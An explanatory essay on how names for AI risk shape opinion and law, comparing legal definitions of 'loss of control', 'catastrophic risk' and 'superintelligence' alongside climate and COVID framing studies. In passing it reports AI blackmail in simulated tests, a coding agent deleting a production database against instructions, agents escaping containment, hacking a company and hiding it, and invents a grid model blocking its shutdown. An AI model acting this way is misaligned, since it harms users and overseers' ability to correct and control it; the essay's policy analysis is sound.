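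Participants first considered mild statements about losing control, such as that people may come to rely too much on AI, and later considered stronger ones, such as that humans may no longer be able to turn advanced AI off. Fewer people agree with a stronger statement, whatever they have been reading, so worry appears to fall in every group, even among people who had just read about catastrophe. The safety-testing questions also changed, so for both topics only the differences between groups are informative.

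Changing only the wording made very little difference. Averaged across articles about language models and recommendation systems, human-like language raised worry about losing control by about 0.03 points compared with plain language, and lowered confidence in safety testing by about the same amount. The subject of the articles made a bigger difference. Relative to where each group started, worry about losing control was about 0.37 points higher among people who read about language models than among those who read about recommendation systems.

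### How to interpret the Bayes factors

A high p-value does not show that a treatment had no effect, since the study may have been too small to detect one. Hou and colleagues therefore used Bayes factors, which compare how well two hypotheses predict the data. In the combined data for the two technologies, the results for worry about losing control were about seven times as probable if the wording made no difference as if it made some difference (a Bayes factor of about 7).

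The researchers followed a convention in which a factor above 3 is moderate evidence, a factor above 10 is strong, and a factor between one-third and 3 is inconclusive. Twelve of the 13 outcomes gave moderate evidence of no effect, including confidence in safety testing and AI's effect on society, which each had a factor of about 8. The evidence was inconclusive for the other outcome, whether AI will match human teachers.

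A Bayes factor of 7 against an effect multiplies the odds that there is no effect by seven, so the final odds depend on what a reader believed beforehand. Someone who began undecided should now be about 88% confident that the wording did not affect how much people worried about losing control. Someone who began 90% sure that it did should still lean that way, at about 56%.

The factor also depends on how large an effect the researchers assumed. Hou and colleagues assumed that a real effect would most likely be within about half a point of zero on a five-point scale. If the assumed effect is smaller, the two hypotheses predict more similar results, and the data are less able to distinguish them. When the researchers halved the assumed size, the factor for worry about losing control fell from 1.9 to 1.1 for articles on language models, which is almost no evidence either way. For articles on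 recommendation systems, it fell from 4.9 to 2.6. The experiment is therefore strong evidence against a large immediate effect but only weak evidence against a very small one.

### What the Doomsday packet changed

The Doomsday packet was included to check that one reading session could change people's answers at all. It contained excerpts from a white paper on catastrophic AI risks, a news report about warnings from the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton and an account of simulated tests in which an AI model resorted to blackmail. Readers became less confident in safety testing and more pessimistic about AI's effect on society. The Bayes factors in favor of a change were about 37 and 147,000, respectively.

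While confidence fell among Doomsday readers, it rose by an average of 0.19 points in the other groups, which answered the same questions about testing. The difference between the two changes was about half a point. A similar comparison suggests that the packet increased worry about losing control, although the researchers' before-and-after test was inconclusive. Agreement fell by only 0.14 points among Doomsday readers, against an average of 0.54 in the other groups.

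Hou and colleagues conclude that the substance of a text may matter more than its style. The experiment supports this view, which is the skeptics' position, but the Doomsday articles differed from the others in more than substance. They took a side and used some urgent language, including a passage that warned that the clock was ticking and called for immediate action. To separate the effect of the facts from that of the alarm, researchers would have to describe the same dangers calmly to one group and urgently to another.

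### How far the objections hold

People who think names matter can object that the effect may build up slowly, as people meet the same words for years in headlines, films and speeches. Hou and colleagues accept this possibility, and their data cannot rule it out. About 89% of their participants had used a chatbot, and most had probably already read many human-like descriptions of AI. A few more pages of such descriptions may have added little, and a few pages of plain language may not have been enough to undo the effect of the earlier ones. No evidence supports the objection yet. Testing it would require following people over months or trying out a term they had never seen.

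Another objection is that a small shift can matter when it affects millions of people. The published p-values imply a margin of error of about 0.12 points either way for worry about losing control, so human-like language is unlikely to have immediately increased that worry by more than about 0.15 points on the five-point scale. The experiment could easily have missed a smaller effect. It had about 360 readers for each version, and would have needed nearly 10,000 to have a good chance of detecting an effect of 0.04 standard deviations, the average that Brugman and colleagues found for metaphorical words.

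Moving fewer than 2 voters in 100 would not have defeated the Swiss deportation proposal, which passed with 53% of the vote, but a shift of that size could decide a closer vote.

The study's main limitation is that Hou and colleagues never asked participants whether they would prefer a ban, a licensing scheme or some other remedy, so their results can't show whether wording affects that preference. They did ask how confident participants were in one remedy, safety testing, and found moderate evidence that the wording made no difference. But a reader could be just as confident in testing as before and still decide, after reading pages about machines that think and choose, that testing is no longer enough.

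The matched articles were also a deliberately narrow test, because they gave both groups the same facts, whereas "takeover" and "gradual disempowerment" suggest different facts. If people who heard those names chose different remedies, skeptics could rightly attribute the difference to information rather than to the name. But that distinction matters little if an official has heard only the name and takes it for a fair summary of the facts.

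## The view that names matter once they are written into law

The third view is that the effect of a word like "takeover" on readers' opinions matters much less than what happens when legislators adopt a term and define it. The definition determines which events a company must report, who is responsible for them and what a government agency may do. A company has to follow that definition, whereas readers can ignore a name, forget it or learn more about the thing it stands for.

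For example, a company that discovers a "critical safety incident" involving one of its most advanced AI models has 15 days to report it to California. If an event falls just outside the definition, the company doesn't have to report it, however alarming it is. This doesn't depend on how people react to words, so someone who finds the wording experiments unconvincing can still accept the third view.

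### "Loss of control" in official documents

"Loss of control" has moved from research papers into law and official guidance, where it has several meanings. The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI is a voluntary way for developers to meet their obligations under the EU's AI Act. Its *Safety & Security Chapter* (Future of Life Institute copy), which covers the most advanced models, lists loss of control among four risks that every signatory has to consider. The Code defines it as the risk of humans "losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model".

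The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a scientific assessment led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, uses the phrase for a much worse situation, in which AI systems come to operate "outside of anyone's control" and regaining control is "either extremely costly or impossible".

US Senators Josh Hawley (Republican) and Richard Blumenthal (Democrat) introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, which gives seven alternative descriptions of a "loss-of-control scenario". An AI system that "subverts oversight or shutdown mechanisms" would qualify, but so would one that "deviates from rules established by human designers or operators". On a literal reading, that includes a customer service chatbot that offers a recipe after its operator told it to discuss only insurance.

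California's legislators used "loss of control" without defining it. *California SB 53* (2025), reproduced in the AGORA archive, lists "loss of control of a frontier model causing death or bodily injury" as one kind of critical safety incident. A frontier model is a general-purpose model whose training took more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Illinois enacted a similar law, SB 315, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, in July 2026. The version the state Senate passed contains the same words and also leaves "loss of control" undefined.

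| Document | Key words | Must control be hard to regain? | Must the harm be severe? | Which AI? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice | "reliably direct, modify, or shut down" | No | No fixed threshold | General-purpose models with systemic risk |
| International AI Safety Report 2026 | "extremely costly or impossible" | Yes | No fixed threshold | General-purpose systems |
| Hawley-Blumenthal bill | Seven alternatives, including "deviates from rules" | No | Only for unpredictable behavior, which must be "harmful to humanity" | Any AI system |
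| SB 53 and SB 315 | "causing death or bodily injury" | Not stated | One death or injury is enough | Frontier models |

These differences affect how officials would classify events that have already happened. In *The Loss of Control Playbook*, published by the safety organization Apollo Research, Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) compare the Code's definition with the one in the 2025 International AI Safety Report. They cite an AI coding system that deleted a company's production database despite explicit instructions to change nothing. The Code's definition could cover such an event because the user could not reliably direct the system, but the Report's could not because people easily regained control.

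The 2025 edition required that there be "no clear path to regaining control". Stix and colleagues point out that this left open whether a possible but very costly recovery would count. The new wording explicitly includes cases where recovery is "extremely costly".

The definitions also differ in how capable the AI must be. The Hawley-Blumenthal bill would count a failure by any AI program as a loss-of-control scenario, although it would place duties only on developers of systems above the 10²⁶ threshold. The Code applies to models that pose "systemic risk", which the AI Act presumes at 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the bill's threshold. The Code lists deception, self-replication and power-seeking as possible sources of lost control but does not require any of them. The International AI Safety Report's definition does not require a particular ability either, although the report identifies some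 that would make loss of control possible, such as evading oversight and carrying out long-term plans. Some researchers reserve the phrase "loss of control" for AI more intelligent than humans.

A very broad definition could make serious cases hard to pick out from trivial ones. A policy practitioner interviewed for *Signals in the Noise* (2026), a paper on detecting loss of control, called the term "poorly defined to date". The paper notes that a chatbot that gets around one of its guardrails is technically a loss-of-control event. Stix and colleagues warn that such false alarms could make people skeptical of the real danger.

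Their solution is to divide loss of control into three degrees:

- Deviation causes some harm or inconvenience but is fairly easy to contain. They place its upper limit at about $1.4 billion in economic losses.
- Bounded loss of control causes great damage and is difficult, but possible, to contain.
- Strict loss of control is permanent and as severe as possible, such as human extinction.

The scale would help an official decide which failures deserve an emergency response, but it would be less useful to one worried about gradual disempowerment, because Stix and colleagues exclude human disempowerment from their work, citing its "uncertain nature".

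Other experts do count slow losses of control. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* defines loss of control to include scenarios that "involve passively ceding control". *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) traces the distinction between passive and active loss of control to the 2025 International AI Safety Report. Loss of control is passive when people delegate important decisions to AI because they trust it or because competitors are doing the same, and active when AI systems circumvent or oppose human oversight. The paper itself examines only the active kind.

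According to *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026), discussion of "loss of control" usually concerns takeover by capable AI systems with the wrong goals, and often leaves "control" undefined. A legislator might choose the term because it sounds broad enough to cover both takeover and gradual disempowerment, but companies and regulators might then apply it to takeover alone.

### Catastrophic risks and critical safety incidents

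SB 53 does define two other terms it relies on. Frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a plan for assessing and reducing "catastrophic risk". All frontier developers must report a "critical safety incident".

A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The harm must arise "from a single incident" in which the model does at least one of these things:

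- gives expert-level help in making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carries out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, without meaningful human oversight;
- evades the control of its developer or user.

New York uses the same definition in its *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, as amended in March 2026. In both states, a fall in share value does not count as property damage. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine calls the Illinois definition "virtually identical" to the other two in *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). The New York and Illinois laws take effect on January 1, 2027.

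The single-incident limit excludes harm that builds up slowly, however large the total. If an AI model escaped its developer's control and killed 60 people in one attack, the event would meet the threshold. If a model's bad medical advice killed one person a month for ten years, twice as many people would die, but no single incident would come close to the threshold.

A critical safety incident can be much smaller than a catastrophe. The term covers harm from a catastrophic risk that has come to pass, but it also covers any loss of control of a model, or unauthorized access to its weights (the numbers that determine its behavior), that causes death or bodily injury to even one person. No harm is required if a model deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially increased catastrophic risk. Deception during a test designed to provoke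 it doesn't count.

That exception could matter in practice. In 2026, OpenAI agents escaped containment during a safety exercise, hacked the AI company Hugging Face and tried to hide what they were doing, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026). This kind of break-in fits several of the Hawley-Blumenthal bill's descriptions of lost control. Under SB 53, if it injures nobody and causes less than $1 billion in damage, the developer must report it only if it qualifies as deception. The developer would have to decide whether the exercise was designed to provoke the behavior, whether the agents deceived the developer or only outsiders, and whether the episode showed a materially increased catastrophic risk. A company could defend either answer to each question.

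### A blackout and a five-year handover

Two invented cases show how much depends on the definitions. Suppose a power company lets a frontier model run a regional grid. One night the model cuts the power and blocks the operators' attempts to switch it off. By the time they regain control six hours later, three people have died and the damage has reached $200 million.

Suppose that, over five years, a state government hands decisions on welfare payments, building permits and school budgets to frontier models. Elected officials approve every step, the models follow their instructions, and nobody is killed or injured. Experienced staff leave and nobody replaces them. By the fifth year, officials can still legally overrule the models, but the government could not function without them.

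The table applies each document to both cases as if its rules were in force there. The entries are one reading of the texts, since no court or agency has ruled on cases like these.

| Document | Blackout | Five-year handover |
|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice | Loss of control; the developer reports the deaths within 10 days | Arguable; the developer considers related risks, but reports only a serious incident |
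| International AI Safety Report 2026 | Not loss of control; no legal duties | Possibly loss of control; no legal duties |
| Hawley-Blumenthal bill | Loss of control; the government tests models for this risk | Probably not loss of control, but perhaps another "adverse AI incident" to test for |
| SB 53 | Probably a critical safety incident; the developer reports within 15 days | No duty |
| RAISE Act | Probably a critical safety incident; the developer reports within 72 hours | No duty |
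| SB 315, as the Senate passed it | Probably a critical safety incident; the developer reports within 72 hours | No duty |

The blackout's three deaths and $200 million in damage are far below the thresholds for catastrophic risk, so the state laws require the developer to report it only if it counts as "loss of control", which they do not define. It counts under the EU Code's definition because the operators could not shut the model down. A company that wanted to avoid reporting could instead cite the *International AI Safety Report 2026* and argue that six hours is too short for a loss of control.

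The text of SB 53 favors reporting, because the legislature's findings give loss of control as an example of the dangers from "malicious uses and malfunctions", and a model that blocks its own off switch has malfunctioned. If the developer discovers the problem while people are still in imminent danger of death or serious injury, it must also inform a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. In New York, a large developer that fails to report an incident faces a penalty of up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for later ones.

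The reporting deadline in the EU Code depends on the harm rather than on the phrase "loss of control". Signatories have two days to report a "serious and irreversible" disruption of critical infrastructure and 10 days to report a death. A power outage that is fixed overnight may not meet the "serious and irreversible" standard. The Code uses "loss of control" instead to specify what developers should assess before they release a model.

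The Hawley-Blumenthal bill would direct the Department of Energy to test advanced models and collect data on how likely "adverse AI incidents" are, including loss-of-control scenarios. A developer that refused to take part could not release its model and would face a fine of at least $1 million a day. The bill would not require anyone to report the blackout.

The handover triggers nothing under the state laws, because there is no single incident, nobody is injured and the models do none of the things on the list. Suppose that wrongful refusals of medical benefits also caused 60 deaths over the five years. Those deaths would exceed the number in the definition of catastrophic risk but would still not arise from a single incident. A regulator could try to treat them as deaths from a passive loss of control, but the finding that refers to "malfunctions" would make that difficult, because the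 models followed instructions.

The state laws also place their duties on the wrong party for a case like this. They require the company that develops a model to assess and report dangers. In the handover, the government is the one giving the decisions away, and the laws do not require it to assess or report anything.

Other documents come closer to covering the handover. The handover meets the International AI Safety Report's test of reversibility better than the blackout does, because rebuilding a civil service would be extremely costly. It is less clear whether the models are "outside of anyone's control", since officials still give them instructions. The Code tells developers to draw on a list of examples when they look for risks beyond the four it specifies. The list includes "concentration of power" and risks to "democratic processes", so a developer would have to consider the handover,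 though it could conclude that its model posed no such systemic risk. It would have to file a report only if its model led to a serious incident, such as an infringement of fundamental rights.

Under the Hawley-Blumenthal bill, adverse AI incidents also include "a significant erosion of civil liberties, economic competition, and healthy labor markets". This is the only wording in the American texts that describes a gradual loss. But the "and" leaves it unclear whether AI has to erode all three. If the bill said "or" instead, the handover would be much more likely to qualify, assuming it restricted people's liberties.

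Officials have had little time to apply any of these terms. Starting January 1, 2027, California's Office of Emergency Services is due to publish annual summaries of reported incidents. Until then, there is little public evidence of how companies interpret "loss of control" when deciding whether to report an incident.

### Two uses of "superintelligence"

On September 3, 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced a bill that would make "superintelligence" the name of a banned product. The bill would permanently ban anyone from developing or deploying superintelligent AI, according to *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, published by Sanders's office. It would also pause advanced AI development until a federal regulator had set safety rules. The bill has not become law.

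Under a ban, who is breaking the law depends on how the law defines what is banned. Sanders and Casar's summary of their bill, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, defines artificial superintelligence in two alternative ways. An AI system qualifies if it can match or exceed human cognitive performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks", or could easily be modified to do so. It also qualifies if it could "plan and execute the disempowerment of humanity", for example by overthrowing the US government.

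AI models already match skilled people at many kinds of work, so the ban might cover existing products, depending on how a court read "a broad range". A statement from Sanders' office, quoted in Gizmodo's *Bernie Sanders Calls for Global Ban on AI 'Superintelligence'*, also includes systems with "dangerous abilities like subverting shutdown commands". *The 2026 Singapore Consensus* notes that today's AI systems have already used related, though limited, abilities to undermine human control in some situations.

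The word "disempowerment" could also mislead someone who reads the summary quickly. A system that can "plan and execute" the disempowerment of humanity could carry out a takeover. Gradual disempowerment needs no plan, and AI systems that are each well short of superintelligence might bring it about. The ban would do little to prevent the five-year handover if the government used only permitted models.

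Sinha recounts President Trump's proposal to rename advanced AI "super intelligence", which came in the same month. To Trump, the word describes an existing technology that Americans should be proud of, while to Sanders and Casar it describes one that nobody should be allowed to build.

If Congress passed the ban, courts would apply the act's own definition of the term, whatever the president called AI. This clash would cause difficulty for drafters in documents that use the word without defining it, such as a budget, an executive order or a contract. Courts usually give an undefined word its ordinary meaning, and "superintelligence" would have two ordinary meanings. If Congress funded "super intelligence" research in one law and banned "artificial superintelligence" in another, drafters would have to state how the two laws fit together.

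The Sanders-Casar bill also directs the United States to seek international agreements against superintelligence. American negotiators would have a harder time if their president used the word for products that American companies were selling. Voters who had picked up the president's usage might think a ban on superintelligence would cover the AI they use at work, though no experiment has tested this.

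A drafter can avoid the problem by inventing a dull term, such as "covered system", and attaching a measurable test to it. SB 53 does this with "frontier model", which it defines by the amount of computing used in training. When California's Department of Technology reviews the definition each year, it must consider whether developers can tell in advance if the law will apply to them, and whether outsiders can verify whether it does. A ban on AI that matches humans across "a broad range" of tasks does badly on the first criterion, since a developer may not know what a model can do until after training it. But a computing threshold measures the size of the training run, which is only a rough guide to how dangerous the model is.

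### Does the remedy come before the definition?

Lawmakers may decide what they want to do and then define their terms to fit. If so, a legal definition mostly records that decision, and studying its wording reveals little about why they made it.

New York's law is good evidence for this view. An earlier version of the RAISE bill, published by the New York State Senate, used the term "critical harm" for at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or at least $1 billion in damage, whether or not they resulted from a single incident. The bill barred large developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of such harm. It also required them to report a broad range of "safety incidents", including some in which a model acted without a user's request.

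Governor Kathy Hochul then reportedly threatened to veto the bill or replace its whole text with California's law (MultiState, *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*, 2026). The compromise adopted much of the California text, including the terms "catastrophic risk" and "critical safety incident". The amended act omits the ban on releasing models that pose an unreasonable risk and lowers the maximum penalty for a first violation from $10 million in the earlier version to $1 million. The governor and the bill's sponsor were bargaining over how strictly to regulate, and the bill took on the new terms as part of their compromise.

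California drafted SB 53 in a similar order. The Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee's analysis described an earlier draft as a "light-touch approach" based on transparency. That draft defined a catastrophic risk as one that would cause more than 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage. The final law lowered the casualty threshold to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, but its main remedies are still published plans and incident reports. Legislators could change the definition without reconsidering what to do about the risk.

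Definitions of superintelligence show even more clearly that a definition does not determine the remedy. The Hawley-Blumenthal bill and the Sanders-Casar summary share much of their wording, including "match or exceed human cognitive performance and capabilities". Hawley and Blumenthal ask the Department of Energy to study whether such AI is likely to arise and to propose options for managing it, including nationalization. Sanders and Casar would ban it. The Hawley-Blumenthal definition is narrower, because a system must also be able to operate autonomously for long periods and potentially alter itself in ways that could escape human control, but that does not explain why one proposal calls for a study and the other for a ban.

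Researchers also choose terms to suit the remedies they have in mind. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) adopts the International AI Safety Report's definition because it is narrow enough for planning emergency responses. Similar reasoning may explain why the state laws don't cover the five-year handover. A report to California must include "the date of the critical safety incident", and a gradual process has no such date. Legislators who had settled on incident reporting had a practical reason to define harm as a series of incidents.

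The objection is convincing about how lawmakers choose a remedy, but the definition still matters. Once a law is in force, the people who apply it have to follow its wording, even where it no longer serves the drafters' purpose. The chairs who led the drafting of the EU chapter assumed that only about 5 to 15 companies would have to meet its obligations. But those obligations depend on the AI Act's computing threshold, and the chairs warned that hundreds of models could exceed it within a few years. They had to ask the European Commission to change or reinterpret the rule.

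Legislators sometimes leave a term undefined, as they did with "loss of control". They have then not tailored its meaning to any remedy, and companies, regulators and eventually courts will decide what it means. California's yearly review may not help, since SB 53 only requires it to cover the definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer". New York's new AI office must look more broadly and, starting in 2028, recommend any updates to the state's law that it considers necessary.

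Definitions can also outlast the bargain that produced them when other legislatures copy them. Illinois copied California's definition of catastrophic risk but added a stronger remedy, annual independent audits of large developers from 2028. The version the state Senate passed has auditors check whether a company complies with rules about catastrophic risk. The definition covers only harm from a single incident, so an auditor could do this job perfectly without examining a risk like the five-year handover.

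## Do alarming names strengthen belief that action can work? Climate and pandemics

Campaigners and journalists usually name a problem long before legislatures define it, and some choose an alarming name, hoping that worried people will act. Others fear that alarm makes people give up. The New Statesman (2021) reported a warning that people who hear about climate change only as a crisis may come to believe that nothing can meaningfully reduce the damage.

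On the first view, a name determines which remedies people favor, so "climate emergency" should raise support for emergency measures. Skeptics expect the name to change very little, because most people already know roughly what climate change is and where their party stands. On the third view, the word matters when declaring an emergency gives a government extra powers. Researchers have tested the first two expectations on more than 20,000 people, for climate change and COVID-19.

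### "Global warming" and "climate change"

For *"Global Warming" or "Climate Change"?* (2011), Schuldt, Konrath and Schwarz asked each of 2,267 Americans one of two questions in spring 2009. They asked some whether the world's temperature had been "going up" over the past 100 years, "a phenomenon sometimes called 'global warming'". They asked the others whether it had been "changing", and used the name "climate change".

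Among Republicans, 60.2% at least leaned toward believing that "climate change" was happening, compared with 44.0% when the question said "global warming". The wording made almost no difference among Democrats, at 86.4% and 86.9%. The gap between the parties was 26 points for "climate change" and 43 points for "global warming". Schuldt and colleagues suggest that a cold winter seems to disprove "warming" but not "change", and that "global warming" more strongly implies that people are the cause, which many conservatives doubted.

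The 16-point difference among Republicans is not the effect of the name alone, because one question said temperatures had been "going up" and the other said they had been "changing." Someone who thinks temperatures rise and fall naturally could truthfully say that they have been changing and deny that they have been going up. Schuldt and colleagues doubt that technical knowledge explains the result, since education made no difference to it, but people don't need technical knowledge to see that "changing" is the easier claim to accept.

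The question measured whether people thought the problem existed, which comes before any judgment of how serious it is. It did not cover whether remedies would work. A nationally representative experiment that did cover support for action (Center for Climate Change Communication, 2014) found the opposite pattern. "Global warming" was associated with stronger emotions and more support for personal and national action than "climate change" was.

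By 2020 the difference in belief had apparently disappeared, according to The Psychologist's *Researchers once found that people believe in "climate change" more than "global warming"* (2020). A name that divided people in 2009 may have stopped dividing them once both terms were familiar and each party's position had settled. That would fit the skeptics' view, but it also implies that a name can matter more while an issue is new.

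### "Crisis" and "emergency"

Feldman and Hart (2021), in *Upping the ante?*, tested the more alarming terms that news organizations had begun to use. They showed 2,333 people fictional tweets that appeared to come from the Associated Press, each with a headline, a picture and the start of a story. The tweets referred to "climate change", "climate crisis" or "climate emergency", and described threats such as wildfires, responses, or both.

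This is one of the few experiments that measured seriousness, support for policy and perceived efficacy together, and the choice of term affected none of them. Axios' *What moves the climate communications needle* (2021) reports that the term made no difference to fear, hope, support for climate policy, intended political action or belief in collective efficacy, meaning people's confidence that they can deal with the problem together. "Emergency" made the news seem slightly less credible and less newsworthy. Nearly 800 people read each term, so the experiment had a good chance of detecting an effect of about 0.15 standard deviations, which is below the usual threshold for a small effect.

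The subject of the tweets did make a difference. People who read about the effects of climate change were more afraid, and less confident that anything could be done, than people who read about action against it. In an earlier experiment by Feldman and Hart (2018), news texts about action also raised hope and reduced fear and anger, generally among both liberals and conservatives.

Reading a few tweets is brief exposure, and Axios notes that years of hearing "crisis" and "emergency" might build support for action or might cause some people to disengage. But two other large experiments also found that changing the term had no immediate effect. In *Climate change terminology does not influence willingness to take climate action*, Goldwert, Doell and colleagues (2024) tested ten terms, from "greenhouse effect" to "global boiling", on 6,132 people, with one experiment in 63 countries and the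 other in the United States. Whichever term people saw, 74% were willing to act in the first experiment and 57% in the second.

Goldwert and colleagues measured willingness to act, which may depend on how serious people think the problem is, their preferences and whether they believe action can work. The measure does not separate these factors. Goldwert told the environmental news site Grist that concrete information about consequences and solutions might do more than terminology.

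In *Should we change the term we use for "climate change"?*, Bruine de Bruin, Kruke and Sinatra tested how different terms affected perceived seriousness and policy support in a national sample of 5,137 Americans. They reported in The Conversation (2024) that they found no evidence that "climate crisis", "climate emergency" or "climate justice" increased people's sense of urgency, support for climate-friendly policies or willingness to act. People who did not recognize a term generally expressed less concern and less support for policy. This is a correlation, and people who have never heard of "climate justice" may simply care less about the subject. It still suggests that a phrase as unfamiliar as "gradual disempowerment" might not rouse the public.

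Alarming terms have also reportedly backfired. According to Grist, researchers in Taiwan found in 2020 that "climate crisis" put off people with a conservative outlook. *Investigating the Best Term for Global Warming*, published by the environmental education association NAAEE, summarizes an exploratory study in which the same term was the most likely to provoke disbelief. Feldman and Hart found no such backlash, so it may depend on the country or have been a chance result.

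### A war or a race

Metaphors have had clearer effects than "crisis" or "emergency". In *Metaphors for the War (or Race) Against Climate Change* (2017), Flusberg, Matlock and Thibodeau gave 3,000 Americans a short invented news article about US efforts to cut carbon emissions. One version described a war against climate change, another described a race against it, and a third used no metaphor and referred to the issue of climate change. People who read about a war saw climate change as more urgent and riskier than did people who read about a race, and they were more willing to save energy and other resources. Whether the article stressed near-term or long-term goals made no difference.

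Answers to the plain version tended to fall between those to the "war" and "race" versions, so an official who replaced ordinary language with "war" should expect a smaller change than the gap between "war" and "race." The results concern seriousness and personal behavior. They don't show whether people would choose a carbon tax over a subsidy for wind farms, or expect either to work.

More recent work suggests that a metaphor may be less persuasive to the people it frightens most. *The climate battle in America* (Gaele, Okonski and Martinez-Cruz, 2025) measured Americans' attitudes to climate change before and after they read about it in the language of war. According to Lancaster University's summary, anxiety rose in both parties, and most among Republicans, but Democrats were more likely to change their attitudes and become willing to act.

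### Names and charts that signal pace

Other climate terms describe how fast the harm will come. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN's climate science body, defines a tipping point as a critical threshold beyond which a system reorganizes, "often abruptly and/or irreversibly". The standard example is the collapse of the Atlantic currents that carry warm water north. *How the phrasing of climate change terminology impacts people's understanding* cites evidence that the public systematically misinterprets eight terms common in IPCC reports, including "tipping point" and "abrupt change".

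The climate scientist James Hansen used the term "tipping points" in a 2005 lecture, and Tim Lenton and Hans Joachim Schellnhuber took it up in a commentary two years later. They wanted to convey urgency. Lenton and Schellnhuber also argued that the idea would help governments choose between strategies, because they could rule out any that clearly failed to avert the risk of reaching a tipping point. They hoped, too, that society might reach a tipping point of its own and move rapidly to a low-carbon economy. More than 200 researchers contributed to a 2023 report that covers both kinds of tipping point.

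Kopp, Gilmore and colleagues argue in *'Tipping points' confuse and can distract from urgent climate action* (2025) that the term does more harm than good, first because it groups together unlike things. The loss of an ice sheet is irreversible and self-reinforcing, but not abrupt on a human timescale. Arctic summer sea ice, which scientists once proposed as a tipping point, seems to shrink in proportion to warming and could recover.

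They also object that a "point" sounds precise when nobody knows where it is. One review put the threshold for the Atlantic currents between 1.4°C and 8.0°C of warming. In some climate models there may be no fixed threshold, because the currents collapse in some runs and survive in others with identical emissions.

This matters for remedies because people confuse tipping points with political targets. Kopp and colleagues cite interviews and survey data from 2017 in which participants in the international climate negotiations commonly made that mistake. Governments chose 1.5°C as a goal for limiting cumulative harm, and it is not a known tipping point. Someone misled by that label might support spraying particles into the stratosphere to keep warming at 1.49°C, or might see no reason to cut emissions once warming has passed 1.5°C.

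Kopp and colleagues present the link to fatalism as a hypothesis for researchers to test. An editorial in *Nature* raised the same worry in 2006, according to Rutgers, Kopp's university. The direct evidence they cite is limited. In a survey by Rob Bellamy, the British public was more doubtful that society could respond effectively to tipping points than to climate change in general. The survey measured perceived efficacy, but the doubts may be reasonable, since a self-sustaining collapse would be harder to stop.

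A 2022 experiment by Formanski and colleagues is a better test of the wording. They randomly assigned people to read about climate change as a linear process, as a nonlinear one with tipping points, or not at all. The linear and nonlinear groups did not differ significantly in their beliefs about efficacy or in how controllable they thought climate change was, so the prospect of sudden change did not make people noticeably more fatalistic or more hopeful.

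But it can make the problem look worse. In *Binary climate data visuals amplify perceived impact of climate change*, Liu and colleagues (2025) showed one group a chart of a town's gradually rising temperatures and another group a chart of whether the town's lake had frozen each year. Both charts reflected the same trend, but people who saw the lake data rated the impact of climate change on the town as more severe and more noticeable.

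The charts differed in subject as well as form, and a lake that no longer freezes is easier to picture than a fraction of a degree of warming. But follow-up experiments with 398 people suggested that yes-or-no data also make a gradual decline in freezes look sudden. *Informing the Boiling Frog* recommends that journalists use this effect by reporting, for example, the disappearance of white Christmases.

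Liu and colleagues measured seriousness, and Formanski and colleagues measured efficacy. Together, the studies suggest that a harm that appears sudden seems more serious than a gradual one, but no easier or harder to prevent. If the same is true of AI, "takeover" is better than "gradual disempowerment" at getting attention, but not at persuading officials that they can do something useful.

A gradual harm can still win official recognition under a plain name. At the 2010 UN climate conference in Cancún, governments agreed on a category of "slow onset events" that includes sea level rise, ocean acidification, melting glaciers, biodiversity loss and the spread of deserts. The 2015 Paris Agreement lists slow onset events as an area for cooperation on loss and damage, alongside early warning systems and emergency preparedness. A country whose farmland is slowly turning salty can therefore raise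 its losses in the same talks as a country hit by a cyclone.

American state laws on AI have no equivalent to the UN category, because their definition of catastrophic risk requires a single incident. The UN category partly supports the view that names matter once officials adopt them. Low-lying island states had pressed for help with rising seas for two decades before Cancún, so the term may have been more a result of their success than a cause of it. Including a harm on an official list also doesn't show that anyone believes it can be managed.

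### The war on COVID-19

In March 2020 the French president, Emmanuel Macron, told the nation six times in one speech that it was at war with the coronavirus. Other leaders used similar language, and critics feared it would lead people to accept authoritarian government. Researchers started a campaign, #ReframeCovid, to collect alternatives.

*Does the COVID-19 war metaphor influence reasoning?* (Panzeri, Di Paola and Domaneschi, 2021) tested whether the critics were right by measuring which remedies people preferred. In June 2020, just after Italy's strict lockdown, 202 Italians each read six short texts on problems such as vaccine distribution and false news, either in plain language or with several military expressions. After each text, they chose three of six statements. For false news, the options included temporarily suspending some personal liberties and always protecting them.

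Across the six texts, a participant could choose up to 18 warlike options. People who read the military version chose 3.37 on average, and those who read the plain version chose 3.04, a difference that could easily be due to chance. With about 100 people in each group, the experiment would probably have missed any effect smaller than 0.4 standard deviations. The result is evidence against a large shift toward authoritarian remedies but provides little evidence about a small one.

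Panzeri and colleagues did find that, among those who read the military version, people further to the right chose more warlike options, as did people who relied more on social media and independent news channels. Neither link appeared among those who read the plain version. This suggests that the metaphor appealed to people already inclined to agree with it, but the researchers were exploring about ten personal characteristics without a firm prediction. The one analysis that compared the two groups directly also pointed to a political difference, but they considered it unreliable because the variables overlapped too much. In the crime experiments, by contrast, Republicans were the less responsive group.

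Schnepf and Christmann (2022), in *It's a war! It's a battle! It's a fight!*, compared military words with "struggle", which is also negative but not military. They measured fear, how fast people thought the coronavirus was spreading and support for restrictions. In April 2020, 174 Americans in their first experiment read about either a "battle" or a "struggle" against the virus. The two groups were equally afraid and equally likely to favor curfews and compulsory masks, but people who read "struggle" were more likely to favor social distancing.

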